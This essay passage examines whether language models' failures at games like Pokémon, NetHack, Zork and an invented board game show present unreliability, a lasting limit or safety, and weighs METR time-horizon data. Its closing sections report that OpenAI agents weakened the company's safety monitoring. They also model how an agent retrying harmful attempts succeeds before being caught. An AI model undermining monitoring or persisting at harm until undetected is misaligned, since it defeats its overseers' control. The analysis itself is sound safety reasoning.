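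The test would need to define time carefully, because counting hours and counting inputs give very different comparisons. Popular Science compares a reinforcement learner that needed four million inputs, or 37 hours of play, with people who work out a new game's mechanics in under ten hours. In hours, the learner took about four times as long. But it made 30 inputs per second. A person pressing two keys a second for ten hours would make 72,000 inputs, less than a fiftieth of the learner's total.

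### The world-model argument

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, trace the weakness to how language models learn. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to maximise

Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

where x_t is the next piece of text and P is the probability the model gave it after reading the text before it. A world model instead learns how a situation changes:

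s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t),

where s is the state of the world and a is an action. Text reveals only part of the state, and different situations can produce the same text. A language model may still learn something about the underlying situation, but nothing in its objective forces it to keep that knowledge consistent and update it correctly after each action. Alaswad and colleagues add that errors accumulate as the output gets longer.

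This is a reasonable explanation of why long play is hard, but it doesn't prove that long play must stay hard. Errors need not accumulate if the agent can recover from them. Companies also train current models with reinforcement learning after training them to predict text. This could teach a model to keep track of a situation, though only experiments can show how well it works.

Alaswad and colleagues invented a two-player board game called FLUX, which starts with a row of five numbers: 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. On each turn, a player doubles or halves one number, rounding down. A number that reaches zero leaves the row. One player, the Shrinker, wins if only one number is left. The other, the Amplifier, wins if the total goes above 20. If neither has happened after 15 moves, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

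A language model turned the written rules into a simulator, in which a reinforcement-learning agent practised for 30,000 games. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro then each played 200 games against this agent, half in each role. The trained agent won 79.0% of the games and the language models won 11.3%. Invalid moves accounted for the rest.

The trained agent had also played 1,000 games in each role against simpler opponents, which gives a baseline for the language models:

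| Opponent of the trained agent | Wins as Amplifier | Wins as Shrinker |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| A simple rule that looks one move ahead | 100% | 0% |
| The three language models, on average | 13.3% | 9.3% |

As the Amplifier, the language models did little better than random play, while a simple rule won every time, so they were losing games they could have won without any long-term planning. They also did not have to remember anything, because the harness showed them the current row on every turn. Alaswad and colleagues say the models lost track of the running total and let it go above 20, but the models only had to add up the numbers in that row, and there were never more than five.

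The trained agent is also a poor example of planning with a world model. It looked up the value of each move in a table of about 3,000 positions per role and didn't work out what would happen next. The test mostly compares a player that has practised for 30,000 games with players that haven't practised. Alaswad and colleagues warn that the result doesn't prove an inherent limit.

The language models in the FLUX paper were also old. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had both been in BALROG's first tests in 2024, and the paper came out in May 2026, the month Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red. It would be inexpensive to repeat the test with a late-2026 model, once playing unaided and once allowed to write its own simulator and use it to search for moves.

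But newer models also lose to specialists at unfamiliar or simple games. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) reports that language models lost newly invented games mostly because agents trained by self-play outplayed them, and seldom because they broke the rules. In one game, OpenAI's o1 left one piece on its starting square throughout and failed to defend its own side of the board. The leading models that Rada and Lisý tested in 2026 won none of their Connect Four games against a search program.

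### Whether language models still fail at games

The third premise is false as a general statement about late 2026. Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots, GPT-6 Astra finished Portal, and four Gemini agents finished Minecraft. The models probably knew a lot about these games, so these results don't refute Togelius's claim about unfamiliar ones. The better evidence against "almost certain failure" is Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games and the leading models' above-median results in Earthborne Rangers.

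These results also changed quickly. In March 2026, leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's official leaderboard, but scores rose within months. In July, models didn't improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, but by October some did.

Models still don't come close to winning NetHack, and Astra loses most of its runs at the hardest setting of Slay the Spire. No language model has passed the test of 100 games. Even in Portal, Astra took much longer than a person would. SIMA 2, a 2025 agent from Google DeepMind, combines an existing game-playing model with Gemini and can play some 3D games it hasn't trained on, according to Popular Science. Togelius and his colleagues still consider such systems far from a human player.

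A common reply is that language models fail at games mostly because they interpret images poorly. According to NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, Togelius said of the early Pokémon streams that a model's first difficulty is understanding what the pixels mean. If that were the whole problem, the failures would be weak evidence about agents that work in text and code.

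*Playing With AI* (2026) is evidence against this. It tested language models on Zork, a text adventure from 1977. The models completed about 10% of the game on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 20%. They kept trying commands that hadn't worked and failed to learn from one session to the next. Turning on their reasoning mode didn't help. Claude Opus 4.5 could do five-hour programming tasks about half the time, yet it did badly at Zork. Trouble interpreting images made Pokémon harder for it, but Zork has no images, so something else must explain why it did worse at Zork than at programming.

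### Long tasks outside games

METR's latest figures suggest that models that struggle in games can still complete other long tasks, so games may not measure a general ability to stay coherent. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, compared with about five hours for Opus 4.5, and that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

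AI progress has surprised even people who study it closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that in January she guessed the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. A horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, in November would be at the top end of what she expected.

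A time horizon, however, isn't the length of time an agent can work by itself, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. A model that writes a correct program in one go doesn't have to stay coherent through days of decisions that depend on one another. It can't take that shortcut in Pokémon, because the character still has to walk everywhere.

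The tasks in METR's earlier suite are also self-contained and clearly specified, and software can score them. Togelius describes programming as a well-behaved game in similar terms, so METR's results on these tasks fit his explanation better than they first seem to.

The exact time horizons are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Such an error is quite possible, because METR estimated the human times for most tasks in the November suite instead of measuring them.

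When one task takes people ten times as long as another, the gap in difficulty for an AI can be small or large. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

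METR's November update also included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Still, Claude Opus 5.5's designs were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

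Agents also score lower on everyday work at AI companies. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours on this work, less than a tenth of the work-week horizon on METR's suite. The agents also fail 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a trained model). This is a problem for a simple version of Togelius's explanation, because these are programming tasks too.

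Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at an 80% success rate. Faisal gives his estimates as about 9 minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart give six hours and nearly nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times longer. The ratios are rough because Naam compares different tasks scored in different ways, but they are in the same range as METR's own finding of much shorter horizons when models operate a computer by looking at the screen.

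Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Models that kept building the same type of deck in Earthborne Rangers had a similar problem. But GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, so models that fall short of the employee standard can still be useful.

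Differences in feedback fit the results better than a split between games and everything else, since models are weak at some games and some office work. Models do well at *Baba Is You*, where they can try something and see the result at once, and at software with good tests. They do worse when a mistake goes unnoticed for a long time, as with the Card Key or a badly designed experiment. This pattern appears across very different tasks, but it hasn't been tested. Connect Four is one exception. Its rules are simple and the whole board is visible, yet the models still lose to search algorithms.

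Results on physical control are also mixed. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Language models can evidently now do some things outside text, but they still often fail at tasks that most adults can do.

The second premise is therefore partly right. Games can reveal weaknesses that also appear in other work, and results in both improved during 2026. But we can't tell from a low score in one game how long an agent can work on something else. Opus 4.5, for example, scored 20% in Zork but succeeded at programming.

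### Whether danger requires long, coherent action

The first premise is most plausible for a plan that an agent must carry out secretly, by itself, over weeks or months. Such a plan would be more like NetHack than Pokémon, because people might shut the agent down after a single mistake. Even a strong model might do badly, since Opus 4.5's software horizon was under half an hour at an 80% success rate, and a secret plan might need far higher reliability.

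An agent with access to important systems can do other kinds of harm in a few minutes. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. Soon afterwards, OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring. These cases show that agents can cause trouble in real computer systems while models still fail at other long tasks, but they don't show that a model can pursue a secret goal for months.

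Some habits that hurt an agent in a game could make it more dangerous at work. In Pokémon, an agent that relies on a false note or doesn't give up when it should mostly wastes time. If the same agent had permission to delete files or change security settings, it could do real harm without having a harmful goal. OpenAI suggested that excessive persistence might explain why some agents weakened its monitoring, although it wasn't sure.

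People can also supply the coherence that a model lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities and judge the results. Newsroom America mentions a METR study according to which AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but agents that need supervision can still speed research up. Similarly, a person with bad intentions could direct an agent that couldn't stay on task for long by itself.

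AutoAscend, a specialized program, beats most language models at NetHack, but nobody considers it dangerous, because it has no goals outside the game and no way to act there. A general model that can write, train or call such programs doesn't have to match their skill itself. Heatz won the Pokémon Emerald race with networks that started from a language model's scripts. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and Lazaro-Gredilla (2026) had a language model write a game's rules as a program, which a search algorithm then used to choose moves. They tested this method on ten games, including four invented for the paper, and it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine.

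Togelius's point about simulators limits this reply. A model can write an accurate simulator of a board game from its rules, but nobody can write one of a company or a government. Even in StarCraft, where practice is easy, Astra's bots rarely beat the strongest human-written ones. Building specialists therefore helps a model most with narrow technical problems, which can still matter, such as finding a flaw in software.

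### Unreliability, a lasting limit and safety

People draw three conclusions from the game results: that agents are unreliable now, that the method behind them has a lasting limit, and that agents are safe. Each conclusion needs separate evidence.

To show that agents are unreliable now, researchers need current models, a clearly described harness and enough attempts to estimate a success rate. The Slay the Spire tests come close to this standard, and Astra's results in them show that reliability can fall sharply when a game leaves less room for error. Results from OpenAI and Epoch AI extend this conclusion to some research work. These figures will probably be out of date within months.

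A lasting limit is much harder to establish, because the failure would have to persist through several generations of models and after researchers had improved the models' vision, memory, tools and training. Most weaknesses studied in games don't meet this standard. Better models overcame the boulder puzzles in Pokémon, PRO-LONG's searchable log roughly doubled NetHack scores, and reinforcement learning made small models much better at Mario and Sokoban.

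Learning something truly new during play is the best remaining candidate for a lasting limit. Small models trained on one game improved little on others. Leading models did improve with practice in Earthborne Rangers, but that result is recent and covers a single game. Togelius's 100-game test would be a good way to check for such a limit if different people repeated it every year with newly released games. If models kept failing while their other abilities improved, the case for a lasting limit would become much stronger.

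Sceptics would also have to say which method they think is limited. NYU Tandon reports that Togelius and his colleagues expect general game playing to need new architectures and ways of learning. The agents of late 2026 already combine text prediction with reinforcement learning, external memory and programs they write themselves. Even if text prediction alone could never produce a good player, that limit wouldn't apply to a system that also uses these other methods.

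Safety doesn't follow from either of the other conclusions, because an unreliable agent may get many attempts. Suppose that each attempt at something harmful succeeds with probability p, that people catch and stop the agent with probability d, and that otherwise it tries again. The chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it is

p / (p + d).

In a hypothetical example, an agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts and is caught in 20% has a 20% chance of succeeding before it is caught. If people catch it in only 1% of attempts, that chance rises to 83%. The danger therefore depends on how well people monitor the agent as well as on its skill. This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which isn't always true. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed at another third, where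 further attempts don't help.

To argue that an agent is safe, its developers would need to show that it can't do serious harm with the tools, copies and human help it might have, that it wouldn't try, or that people would stop it in time. Game results give partial evidence about the first and none about the other two. In nearly every test described here, a person gave the model its goal and wanted it to win. Fable 5 finishing Pokémon and Opus 4.5 spending weeks in Silph Co. are evidence about what those models can do, but not about which goals they would pursue if nobody had given them one.
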